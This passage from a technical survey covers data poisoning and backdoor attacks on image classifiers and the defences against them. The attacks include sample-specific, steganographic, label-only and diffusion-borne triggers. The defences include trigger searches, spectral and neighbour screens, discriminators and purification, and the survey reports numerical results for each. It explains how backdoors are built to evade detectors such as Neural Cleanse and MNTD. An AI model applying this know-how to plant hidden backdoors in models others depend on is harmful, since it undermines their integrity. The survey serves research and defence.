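where x and x′ are two images and g(x) and g(x′) are their triggers. If two images are 10 units apart and their triggers 2 units apart, the loss is 5. Moving the triggers to 5 units apart lowers it to 2.

A trigger made for one image could still work on another, so the attacker also includes mismatched triggers in the training data to make the victim model learn whether a trigger belongs to its image. The attacker adds the image's own trigger and the target label to 10% of the images. Another 10% receive a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. The rest stay clean.

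On CIFAR-10, matching triggers succeeded 99.32% of the time, and clean accuracy was 94.65%. With mismatched triggers, the network still classified 88.16% of images correctly, so the attack depends heavily on the match, although a wrong trigger lowers accuracy somewhat. The attacker trains the whole network and hands it to a customer. This is a realistic danger for a company that downloads a finished model, but someone who can only upload pictures could not carry out this attack.

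### Hiding a message in the training images

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) achieves something similar by changing only data. Its technique comes from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures. An encoder network learns to hide a short string in an image while changing its appearance as little as possible, and a decoder network learns to read the string back. Training them requires no access to the victim model. The attacker picks a string to stand for the target class, hides it in some of the training images and changes their labels.

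The pixel changes differ from picture to picture, but they all encode the same message in a form that a neural network can detect, which gives the victim model something consistent to learn. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on 200 ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% without poison. Poisoning 2% of the images was enough for a success rate above 95%.

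The most altered pixel in an ImageNet poison changed by about 83 levels on average, although Li and colleagues call the triggers "invisible" and judged that the images still looked natural. The triggers are also less specific to each image than the paper's title suggests. When Li and colleagues added the noise made for one image to another, the attack succeeded 23.3% of the time on ImageNet but 98.1% of the time on photographs of faces. They suggest that faces are so alike that a trigger made for one works on most others.

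### DeepPoison and its two discriminators

Unlike the attacks above, *DeepPoison* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does not require the attacker to alter the test image. Its generator alters training images of one class so that they contain hidden features of a second class. On MNIST, for example, it adds features of a 9 to pictures of 4s. The altered pictures still look like 4s, but a classifier trained on them apparently learns to classify ordinary 9s as 4s.

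Two networks judge the generator's work. The first is a normal discriminator, which compares poisons with genuine images. Chen and colleagues describe the second as a discriminator too, but it is really a feature extractor taken from the classifier under attack, and it doesn't separate real images from generated ones. The combined loss is

L = L(GAN) + α · L(features) + β · L(pixels).

The first term rewards poisons that the discriminator classifies as genuine. The second measures how far a poison's features are from those of the other class, and the third measures how far its pixels are from those of the original image. The weights α and β balance the attack's strength against its concealment.

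Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 91.74% on two face datasets with a 7% poisoning rate. On MNIST, the attack worked better between digits that look alike.

This attack is closer to feature collision than to an ordinary backdoor, but it targets a whole class instead of one photograph. Normal pictures of the second class trigger the hidden response, so an owner who checked accuracy class by class would see the damage. Chen and colleagues left the problem of keeping the model usable after the attack to future work. The attacker also has to know how the victim computes features.

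The claim that DeepPoison outperforms similar attacks is weakly supported. The researchers tested the hypothesis that it was worse than four other inconspicuous attacks, with and without a defence. Seven of the eight p-values were above 0.05, which they took as proof that the hypothesis was false. But a p-value above 0.05 means that the test failed to reject the hypothesis.

### Changing only the labels

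In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (November 2025), Xu, Yang and colleagues present an attack that changes only some of the training labels and leaves every pixel of the images intact. Checking the images for edits is therefore not enough to protect a company that pays outsiders to label them.

The trigger must then be something that already occurs in the data, such as a certain background colour. Earlier attacks of this kind reduced the classifier's accuracy because ordinary test images can have the same feature, and the classifier mislabels those too. Exceeding a 50% success rate often required lowering clean accuracy by more than eight points on average.

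Xu and colleagues trained a generator to find a better feature. It receives a real image, the image's class and a bit (0 or 1). A discriminator keeps the output realistic, while a third network, the recogniser, predicts the bit from the output. The generator therefore learns to make a natural-looking change that is easy to detect. Because all the networks are given the class, the change tends to be one that occurs within classes and doesn't help to distinguish them.

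The recogniser then scores each real training image on how much it looks like the switch was on, and the attacker relabels the highest-scoring images. At test time, the generator applies the same change to any image the attacker wants misclassified.

| Share of images from other classes relabelled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| 0.1% | 98.5% | 45.9% |

On CIFAR-10, 0.1% is just 45 images. Clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on both datasets. The attack depends on finding the right feature. When Xu and colleagues instead relabelled the darkest 1% of CIFAR-10 images and trained the generator to imitate them, the success rate was 42.9%.

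The attack assumes that the attacker tells the generator the true class of each test image. Xu and colleagues always supplied the correct class and did not test an estimated one. Attackers will usually know what their own picture shows, so the assumption is mild for a single image, but it matters for an automated attack on many. A control experiment gives some idea of how much the attack depends on the class. When they removed the class from all the networks, the success rate with 1% relabelled fell only to 98.9% on CIFAR-10, and to 84.7% on CIFAR-100.

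The attacks by generator compare as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker controls in training | What the attacker does at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues | The victim's whole training, or images and labels | Adds a generated patch |
| Nguyen and Tran | The victim's whole training | Adds a pattern made for that image |
| Li and colleagues | Some images and their labels | Hides a message in the image |
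| Chen and colleagues | Some images, with knowledge of the victim's features | Nothing |
| Xu and colleagues | Some labels | Changes a natural feature of the image |

### Backdoors carried by synthetic images

People with few training images now often add synthetic ones made by a diffusion model. An attacker who supplies the synthetic images can put a trigger in them. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (February 2026) found that existing clean-label triggers were much less effective on synthetic images than on photographs.

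They attribute this to confidence, which they measured as the probability a clean classifier gave to the correct class after the trigger was added. On a ten-class set of ImageNet pictures, the average was 0.33 for photographs and 0.45 for synthetic images. Turner and colleagues used the same reasoning, that the victim classifier relies less on the trigger if it can still recognise the picture.

Their own attack adds the trigger while the diffusion model is making the image. At an intermediate stage, the model's internal representation z becomes

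z′ = (1 + w)z + b,

where w and b are learned once and are the same for every poison. The remaining steps of denoising then blend the change into the picture. This lowered the average confidence to 0.38 and raised the attack success rate by 46.43% on average across several datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The surrogate that guided the learning had the same design as the victim.

Confidence is probably only part of the explanation. On a collection of pet pictures, confidence with the existing trigger was 0.29 for photographs and 0.30 for synthetic images, a difference too small to account for a large drop in success. On the ImageNet pictures, confidence was still higher with the new attack than with the old one on photographs.

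Guided Diffusion Poisoning can plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in the training data. Souri and colleagues chose a random patch as the trigger and a pair of classes. The patch was meant to make the network misclassify only images from the first class, as members of the second. To compute the attacker's gradient, they replaced the single target image with a sample of patched images from the first class, labeled as the second. Gradient matching then produces poisons that train the network roughly as those patched images would have, so it learns to associate the patch with the wrong label.

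With 50 poisons, the attack has a reported success rate of 47.7%, compared with 29.1% for Sleeper Agent, an earlier attack that starts from existing photographs with large gradients. With 25 poisons, Sleeper Agent's success rate was just over 10%. Sleeper Agent already selects its starting images, so selection is less likely to explain the whole gain here than in the targeted tests.

### Why varying triggers are hard to search for

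Many defences look for one pattern that works on every image. Neural Cleanse, the best known, tests a trained classifier by finding, for each class, the smallest change that moves a whole set of clean images into that class. It flags the classifier if one class needs a far smaller change than the others. If the trigger is a 3 × 3 patch, changing nine pixels is enough for the target class, while another class might need a hundred. If every image has its own trigger, no set of nine pixels works on all of them, so the target class no longer needs an unusually small change.

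Another defence, STRIP, blends a suspicious test image with various clean ones. The classifier's answers usually vary across the blends of a normal image, but a fixed trigger tends to produce the same answer. A trigger that works only on the image it was generated for can stop working when that image is blended with another, so the answers can vary as they would for a normal image.

The attack by Nguyen and Tran passed both tests. It is the clearest evidence that variation itself defeats the search, because the victim had a single target class and the training prevented each trigger from working on other images.

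Other attacks also evaded Neural Cleanse, but they differ from BadNets in more than one way. Salem and colleagues gave every class a backdoor, which leaves no normal class for comparison. Li and colleagues hid messages across the whole image, while Neural Cleanse favours small patterns. On faces, the trigger made for one image worked on nearly all the others, yet Neural Cleanse still found only meaningless patterns. Photo-filter triggers cause a similar problem, even though every image gets the same filter.

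Variation gives less protection against a detector that doesn't search for a pattern. One such detector, MNTD, is a classifier trained on many clean and backdoored networks to tell them apart. Salem and colleagues trained 50 copies of it, and 98% flagged the network backdoored by their conditional generator. They then trained another copy on separate data and used it as a discriminator while training the generator and the victim network. Only one of the 50 detectors flagged the resulting network. They tested this only with the conditional generator but expect it to work with random patches too, which is plausible because MNTD examines the network and not the trigger. The attacker would still have to control the victim network's training.

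## Can poisoned examples be found before training?

A defender can screen the training set and reject suspicious examples before training the final classifier, whereas Neural Cleanse and MNTD examine a classifier that is already trained. Some screens require the defender to train a provisional network on the suspect data first. The defender then trains a new network on the remaining examples.

### What a small error rate costs

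Suppose a training set of 50,000 images contains 50 poisoned images, and a screen catches 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly rejects 1% of the clean ones. The screen removes 45 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones, so only about one in 12 rejected images is poisoned.

The screen works well for training, because losing 1% of the images hardly affects accuracy. It is less useful to a defender who wants to inspect the rejected images or prove that an attack took place, because it would reject about 500 images even from a dataset with no poison. Knowing which class was poisoned helps a great deal. If all 50 poisons belong to one class of 5,000 images and the defender screens only that class, the screen removes the same 45 poisons and only about 50 good images.

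### High loss

A wrong label usually produces a high loss, because the network already predicts a different one. Yang and colleagues used this to build an alarm for networks that keep retraining on new data. It records a warning whenever an incoming example's loss exceeds a threshold. After enough warnings, it measures the network's accuracy on validation data and, depending on the result, either reports an attack or clears the warnings. The alarm adds little computation because training already calculates the loss. The validation examples are the only trusted data it needs. On MNIST, every randomly chosen input with an artificial label had a higher loss than any normal example.

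Mislabelled inputs are an easy test for this alarm. It would probably miss error-minimising noise, which is designed to lower the loss. The timing of the measurement also matters, because a network that has already trained on poison may fit it almost perfectly, as the victim networks did in Fowl and colleagues' experiments. The accuracy check is another weakness, because targeted poison and backdoors hardly affect ordinary accuracy, so the alarm would dismiss any warnings they triggered.

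### Distance from trusted examples

The outlier test that pGAN's poisons passed needs trusted images of every class, and it fails when the poisons are more typical than the real data. Simpler distance screens need no trusted data because they measure from the average of each class in the suspect dataset. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested two such screens. One uses the distance to the class average, and the other, the slab screen, measures that distance only along the line through the two class averages.

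Suppose the averages are (1, 0) for class A and (9, 0) for class B. An example at (1, 6) labelled A is 6 units from its class average, but none of that distance is in the direction of B, so its slab score is zero. An example at (5, 0), also labelled A, is only 4 units from the average, but it is halfway to B. The plain screen ranks the first example as more suspicious than the second, and the slab screen reverses that order. Both screens miss poisoned examples close to the average of their labelled class.

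### Disagreement with neighbours

In feature collision, the poison looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", but its features are close to those of fish images. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a screen for such poisons. For each training image, the screen finds the k others with the closest features and rejects the image if its label differs from their most common label. With a suitable k, it found virtually all the poisons from two clean-label attacks and removed few clean images. It needs no verified examples, but most of the labels in the training set must be right.

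Poisons that are close together can outvote their genuine neighbours. If m poisons surround the target, each has m − 1 neighbours with its own label, and the target's true class wins only if k is greater than 2(m − 1). For 50 poisons, k must be at least 99. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that the screen caught every poison once k reached about twice the number of poisons. But in one test, stopping the attack completely required a k above 150 and removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. The screen mostly failed when the poisons outnumbered the genuine images in the target's class, because there were too few correct labels nearby to win the vote.

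Poison also lacks this sign if its features never get close to another class. In the *SAGE* tests, with 500 poisons and a perturbation bound of 8/255, the neighbour screen found an average of only 19 made by gradient matching. It found only 34 made by feature collision, even though it is best suited to that attack. The tight bound may have kept most of these poisons from reaching the target.

### Unusual directions in feature space

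Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisons that are unusual as a group. Their screen trains a network on the suspect data and then handles each label separately:

1. Take the feature vector rᵢ of each image with that label from one of the network's later layers.
2. Calculate the average vector r̄ and subtract it from each rᵢ.
3. Find the direction along which the results vary most. This is the vector v of length 1 that maximises the sum of ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)² over all the images.
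4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², which is its own contribution to that sum.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores.

Suppose a label has ten images with two features each. Four clean images are at (0, 1), four are at (0, −1), and two poisons are at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). After subtracting the average, the squares of the first feature add up to 8 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 40 and those of the second to 8, so v points along the first feature. Each clean image scores 1 and each poison scores 16.

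The method works because a network strengthens any feature that helps it predict the label, including a trigger. It failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to raw pixels.

They tested the screen on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 mislabelled poisons in one class. In most runs it removed all or nearly all of them, though in the worst case 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate in their main results was within one percentage point of the rate for a clean network.

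The defender needs no trusted images but has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisons, and the screen removes 1.5 times that many images from every label. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 images from CIFAR-10, at least 3,500 of them clean. Accuracy still stayed between 92% and 93%.

The poisons must also stand out. Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if

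‖μ(clean) − μ(poison)‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where each μ is a group's average, σ² is the most either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the label, which must be below one half. At a share of 10%, the averages have to be about 7.7σ apart. At 1%, they have to be about 24.5σ apart, so the guarantee demands much more of rare poison.

If the two poisons in the example move to (1, 0), the clean images' second feature varies most. The clean images still score 1 but the poisons score 0, so the screen removes only clean images. Something similar seems to have happened in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which describes a backdoor whose poisons look like clean images of their class. The researchers applied the screen to the class they knew contained the poison, where 100 of the 800 images were poisons, and had it pick out 135. A random choice of 135 would have included about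 17 poisons, but for most pairs of classes the screen found none.

### Discriminators as screens

*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; not the group behind DeepPoison) screens training data with a GAN's discriminator, which learns to recognise genuine data. The defender starts with trusted images amounting to 20% of the training set, then uses a first GAN to generate similar images until the combined set is as large as the original dataset. A classifier helps this GAN by checking whether each generated image matches its label. The defender then trains a second GAN on the combined set and uses its discriminator to score every suspect image together with its label.

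The threshold is the average score on the expanded set minus 1.96 standard deviations. For CIFAR-10 this was −0.573 − 1.96 × 0.211 = −0.986. If the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of them fall below the threshold, or 1,250 in a clean dataset of 50,000. Some of the tests used equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, where false alarms matter much less than they would with 50 poisons.

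De-Pois can screen for several kinds of attack without knowing which one to expect. On CIFAR-10, it sorted 87% of images correctly when the poison came from a clean-label attack, slightly below the neighbour screen's 91%. It sorted 78% correctly for pGAN, which trains its poisons against a discriminator. Chen and colleagues also tested it against Yang and colleagues' attack on MNIST, but they made the poisons with the slower direct gradient method, so the test doesn't show how well De-Pois detects poisons made by that attack's generator.

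The need for trusted data is a bigger limitation. Average accuracy fell from about 90% to 70% as the trusted share shrank from 5% to 0.5%, and poison among the trusted images also lowered it. A defender who has 10,000 clean images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, could simply train on them, and Fowl and colleagues' classifier reached 87.90% by doing so. *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense* (Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq, 2022) showed on MNIST that an attacker who knows how De-Pois works can copy its discriminator and alter images to get past it.

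Smutny (2025) tried a simpler version in which each discriminator checks a single class. For each MNIST digit, Smutny trained a generator and discriminator on 1,000 clean images and kept only the discriminator. Most of the discriminators gave lower scores to other digits, so they could flag wrong labels. But the one for 4s scored 1s and 9s higher than real 4s.

To detect altered images with correct labels, Smutny set the discriminators' threshold for each digit at the average score of a separate group of clean images of that digit. The test used 2,000 images, half of them altered. The discriminators for some digits found all the altered images once the perturbation reached 0.2, and those for every digit did at 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.2 is 51/255, several times the 8/255 or 16/255 common in attacks on colour photographs. A threshold at the average rejects about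 half of clean images if their scores are spread evenly around it. Smutny reports a steady number of false alarms and recommends the discriminators only as a first check before other methods. The test covered only one simple dataset and one kind of perturbation.

### Starting from a few confirmed poisons

*SAGE*, from October 2026, needs far fewer verified examples, but some of them must be poisons. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the defender has two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 converts every image into features. The screen then estimates the probability that an image is poison as

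Σ exp(τ · sⱼ) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sⱼ),

where sⱼ is the image's similarity to verified example j, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ sets how much the closest examples dominate. The screen removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons, 0.7 to the two clean images of its own class and 0.3 to the other 18. The estimate is 0.86, so the screen removes it.

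The tests covered three targeted attacks (feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching) and four clean-label backdoors. Against the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the screen found at least 480 of 500 poisons on average and removed 769 to 995 images in total. It wrongly rejected between 0.6% and 1.0% of the clean images, close to the rate in the opening example. At the same rates, most of the rejected images would again be clean if there were 50 poisons instead of 500.

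After this screening, the targeted attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, but the screening may not fully explain the low rate. At a bound of 16/255, the neighbour screen removed 225 images in total, including only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. The attack's success rate still fell from 95% to 10%, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. Removing 0.5% of the training images should not lower accuracy by almost five points. The researchers may have trained the screened and unscreened classifiers differently, which could also have weakened the attack. The counts of poisons found are therefore more reliable evidence of how well the screen works than the success rates are.

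The screen did worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It found 126 of 250 poisons and cut Bullseye Polytope's successes from six to two in 20 trials. Backdoors also survived more often. The next table compares SAGE with SPECTRE, which refines the spectral method, and FLARE, which looks for unusual activity in all of a network's layers. The Narcissus attack generates its own trigger, while the three "Wicked" attacks use fixed triggers and select which images to poison.

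| Backdoor on CIFAR-10 | Success rate, no screen | SPECTRE | SAGE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 89.6% | 27.2% | 7.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 56.1% | 46.2% | 10.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 76.1% | 34.0% | 7.2% |

FLARE has the lowest success rates because it discards so much data that accuracy on clean images falls to between 46% and 55%. With SAGE, accuracy stays above 92%.

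Finding the first two poisons could be the hardest part. If 50 of 50,000 images are poison, an expert who never misses one would have to check about 2,000 random images to find two. *SAGE* cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. At that rate, they would have to check more than 14,000 images. The method also assumes that the unknown poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, which would probably weaken them somewhat, but the researchers did not test this.

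### Attackers who know the screen

Every screen accepts some examples, and an attacker who knows the screen can search among those for the most damaging poison. On the number line, suppose a screen rejects anything labelled A that is more than 4 units from the original class average of 1. It rejects a poison at 13 but accepts one at 5. Four poisons at 5 raise the average of A to 3.29 and the boundary to 6.14, which changes the label of the input at 6. They also pass a different screen that measures the distance to an example's third-nearest neighbour, because each poison has three others at the same point.

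Koh and colleagues tested both ideas together, keeping the poisons within the limits and clustering them, against five screens: the plain distance and slab screens, a loss screen, one that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour, and one that flags examples outside the main directions of variation. Each screen removed the most suspicious 5% of every class, and the attacker could add 3% poison. That amount moves the class averages little, so the attacker can work out the limits in advance. Clustering makes the classifier more likely to fit the poisons, which lowers their loss, and makes their direction look like part of the normal variation.

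Poisoned examples can be clustered together without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, an attacker can achieve any result possible with many different poisoned examples by using copies of just two, one in each class. The proof assumes that the region of inputs the defender accepts is fixed and has no dents or holes. Deleting exact duplicates gains the defender little, because the attacker can add slight noise to each copy.

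Their attacks raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five screens the defender used. None of the earlier attacks they tested got past the screens. The fastest of their three methods first chooses a bad classifier and then looks for poisoned examples that make training produce it, much as Gradient Canceling later did. This method reached 17% error on the spam data in 27 seconds, while following the gradient of the test loss took 286 minutes.

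The first reply to this argument is that the screens still limited the damage. Without the plain distance screen, an attacker could have moved the classifier as far as they liked. For some datasets, the remaining damage is small. Earlier work by the same three authors had shown that the plain distance and slab screens together provably protect a linear classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and the new attacks barely affected that classifier. No such guarantee held for the spam and film-review data.

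The attacker in these tests also had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When the defender used a different loss or a shorter training run, the loss screen prevented much of the damage. The poisons only had to satisfy statistical rules, so a person might have noticed that their word counts could not come from a real sentence. The classifiers were linear, and Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work on neural networks. Later work on pretrained networks suggests that concealment makes poisons much less effective there, since those of Lu, Yang and colleagues lost most of their effect when they had to resemble real images.

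Trusted data would make the limits harder to manipulate, but Koh and colleagues considered it an open question whether a small amount is enough. They were sceptical that a better model of genuine data, such as a GAN, would solve the problem. Even a perfect model must accept rare but real examples, and an attacker can send many of those. If class A genuinely produces an occasional 5, a test that judges the realism of each example separately cannot reject the four poisons, so a defender would have to notice that there are too many of them.

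### When every image is altered

Screening suits rare poison because the defender can discard some good images and compare the rest with a clean majority. Unlearnable data removes both advantages when the owner has altered every image. Filtering by loss fails because error-minimising noise keeps the loss low on all the images. Comparing an image's label with those of its neighbours may also fail, since the neighbours may share both its noise and its label. The guarantee for spectral filtering doesn't apply either, because it requires poisoned images to be a minority within their label.

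A defender with trusted images could still discover that the dataset as a whole is unusual, as the classifier that looked for dark borders did with filtered images. But rejecting the whole dataset leaves only the trusted images to train on. Screening is useful again if part of the dataset is clean, particularly when the noise is of a kind that interferes with learning from the clean part. If every image is poisoned, a defender who wants to use the dataset has to repair the images, for example by purification, or train in a way that resists the noise.

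## Can poison be removed from images or resisted in training?

Purification means processing every image to try to remove the poison while keeping the picture intact. A defender can instead leave the images unchanged and train in a way that reduces the poison's influence.

### Moving images towards natural ones

Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, built two purifiers. One uses an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a single number called its energy. Training makes the energy low for natural images, and the poisoned images in their tests had noticeably higher energy than clean ones. The purifier lowers it by repeating a small step,

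x′ = x − s∇G(x) + √(2s) · n,

where G is the energy, s is the step size and n is fresh random noise. Suppose s is 0.00005 and the gradient for one pixel stays at 40. Each step lowers the pixel by 0.002 and adds noise of about 0.01. The noise is larger in any single step, but much of it cancels out over time. After 100 steps the pixel has dropped by 0.2, while the noise has added up to only about 0.1.

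The other purifier is a diffusion model, which adds a limited amount of noise to an image and then removes it. Bhat and colleagues trained it on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise levels. It doesn't have to create images from pure noise, so it can use all its capacity to repair existing images.

Purification needs enough steps to remove the poison but not so many that it changes the picture. After about 150 steps of the energy-based model or 75 of the diffusion model, a purified image was closer to the original clean image than to the poisoned version.

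### Forcing images through a codebook

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) purifies an image in a single pass. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid with a list of 256 numbers at each position. The purifier replaces each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512 lists, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Choosing among 512 entries takes 9 bits, so the whole grid holds 576 bits, compared with 24,576 in the original image, which leaves little room for a faint pattern.

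Suppose two codebook entries are (0, 0) and (4, 0), and poison moves an image's features from (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.3). Both points are nearest to (0, 0), so the change disappears. But if the features start at (1.9, 0), a shift of 0.2 is enough to select the other entry, and the rebuilt image changes more than the poison changed the original. An attacker who knew the codebook could try to exploit this. The published tests used existing attacks not adapted to the purifier.

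Without its discriminator, the purifier still blocked the poison, but the rebuilt images were blurry and the classifier's accuracy fell. A codebook of only 64 entries was enough to bring attack success close to zero.

### How well purification works

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The victim adapted a pretrained network in the Bullseye Polytope test and trained from scratch in the other two. Largely the same research group developed all three purifiers.

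| Defence | Gradient matching: attack success, clean accuracy | Narcissus backdoor: attack success, clean accuracy | Bullseye Polytope: attack success, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44%, 94.8% | 44.0%, 94.9% | 46%, 89.8% |
| JPEG compression | 0%, 90.0% | 1.8%, 92.9% | 0%, 90.4% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1%, 93.0% | 1.4%, 92.9% | 0%, 87.5% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0%, 90.9% | 1.6%, 91.0% | 0%, 91.5% |
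| PureVQ-GAN | 0%, 92.8% | 1.6%, 94.6% | 0%, 91.4% |

JPEG compression, which needs no trained model, stops these attacks about as well as the purifiers and lowers accuracy by at most a few points. The purifiers' advantage is clearer on harder tests. On CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes, Narcissus succeeded 18.9% of the time on average after JPEG compression, but 92.1% for the worst class. With the diffusion purifier instead, these rates were 4.8% and 7.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in 10% of cases after compression and 2% after energy-based purification. The diffusion purifier stopped it completely but lowered the classifier's accuracy from 65.2% to 50.5%.

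Purification is much less effective against strong poison. When Narcissus altered every image in the target class by up to 16/255, it succeeded 99.4% of the time with no defence, 77.5% with the energy-based purifier and 69.4% with the diffusion purifier. Alternating repeatedly between the two purifiers lowered the success rate to 53.8%, but Bhat and colleagues had to search extensively for settings that made the combination work.

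On the hardware tested, training a classifier took 3,690 seconds. Energy-based purification added 923 seconds and diffusion-based purification added 4,181, not counting the time to train the purifiers. A defender has to purify a dataset only once, however many classifiers later train on it. Branch and colleagues report that their single-pass method is more than 50 times faster than methods that take hundreds of steps.

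### A purifier trained on poison

A purifier trained on poisoned images might treat the poison as natural and leave it in place. Bhat and colleagues tested this by adding Narcissus poison for all ten classes to the purifiers' training data. With poison of up to 8/255 in both the purifier's and the classifier's training data, the attack succeeded 1.6% of the time after energy-based purification, the same rate as with a purifier trained on clean data.

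At 16/255 in both, the attack's success rate after energy-based purification rose from 8.7% to 17.7%. With the diffusion purifier, it fell from 4.6% to 2.9%, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 90.3% to 83.7%. PureVQ-GAN achieved the results in the table even though it was trained on the same dataset as the classifier, including the 1% of images that were poisoned.

A purifier probably works better when a low share of its training images is poisoned, because it still learns mostly from clean ones. It loses that advantage if it has only unlearnable data to learn from. *ECLIPSE* (2024) therefore starts with a very small set of clean images, enlarges it and trains a diffusion model on the result. Random noise hides some kinds of poison better than others, so a further step removes the poison that remains.

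### Compression and greyscale

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) showed that simple compression weakens 12 methods of making unlearnable data, challenging the belief that such data has no practical countermeasure.

Converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one weighted average, commonly using weights of 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114. If noise raises red by 8 levels and lowers green by 4, the average changes by only 0.04, so the conversion removes almost all of the noise. Noise that raises all three colours by 8 also raises the average by 8, so the conversion doesn't reduce it.

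JPEG compression rounds the strength of each wave pattern in an image, usually more coarsely for fine detail. If the rounding step is 40, strengths of 90 and 98 both become 80, so compression removes any poison that changed one to the other.

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared defences on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. The table shows the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 for five of its nine poisons. "Strong augmentation" is UEraser-Max, which makes several heavily distorted versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

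| Poison | No defence | Greyscale | JPEG | Strong augmentation | Diffusion purification | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConfuse | 15.2% | 85.6% | 83.6% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 76.9% |
| Error-minimising | 20.8% | 92.0% | 80.7% | 93.6% | 75.6% | 82.5% |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 6.3% | 11.0% | 84.1% | 79.1% | 87.8% | 79.9% |
| Autoregressive | 11.7% | 35.2% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 88.6% | 81.2% |
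| One pixel per image | 14.7% | 19.9% | 78.5% | 78.0% | 66.2% | 15.0% |

Converting images to greyscale works very well against some poisons and barely at all against others. JPEG compression is more consistent, but it never restores accuracy to the roughly 94% achieved by clean training. Most of that shortfall comes from the compression itself. In a March 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a network trained on clean images scored 82.7% after this kind of compression. Networks trained on eight kinds of unlearnable data scored between 80.8% and 83.1% with the same compression, so it had removed nearly all the effect of the poison.

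Diffusion purification gave a similar result in the same comparison, with accuracy of 89.2% for clean images and 85.1% to 88.7% for the eight poisons. Zhu and colleagues' own poison was the hardest to remove overall, but the best of six specialised defences raised accuracy on it to 86.2%.

These defences recover less accuracy on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Qin and colleagues measured 32–41% accuracy with JPEG compression against three poisons, and 42–63% with strong augmentation.

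An attacker who expects compression can design a trigger to withstand it. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that compression disables earlier invisible triggers, then introduced one created by compression. The attacker compresses some regions of a poisoned image more than others, and the classifier learns to respond to that pattern. This trigger survives a second round of JPEG compression much better than the earlier ones, though how well depends on the quality setting and the regions chosen.

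### Removing the directions that predict the label

If every image in a class carries the same noise, even a linear classifier can find it. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, turned this into a defence called orthogonal projection:

1. Train a linear classifier on the poisoned images for a short time. It learns one list of weights per class, which tends to resemble the noise for that class.
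2. Convert the lists into a matrix Q whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
3. Replace each image x with x − QQᵀx, which removes everything in the image that lies along those directions.
4. Train the real network on the result.

Projection can remove class noise from an image, but it also removes whatever the clean image had in the noise's direction. Suppose a two-pixel image, (2, 1), is poisoned with class noise of (3, 4), giving (5, 5). The noise points along q = (0.6, 0.8). The poisoned image has a component of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 in that direction, and subtracting 7q leaves (0.8, −0.6). The clean image has a component of 2, and subtracting 2q leaves the same result. CIFAR-10 images lose only ten of their 3,072 directions, but a network trained on clean images scored 90.2% with projection and 94.4% without it.

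| Poison on CIFAR-10 | No defence | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, same noise for a whole class | 14.5% | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| One pixel, same position for a whole class | 15.4% | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| Error-minimising, different noise for each image | 24.6% | 65.2% | 85.6% |
| Error-maximising | 8.0% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| Autoregressive | 13.8% | 13.0% | 84.1% |

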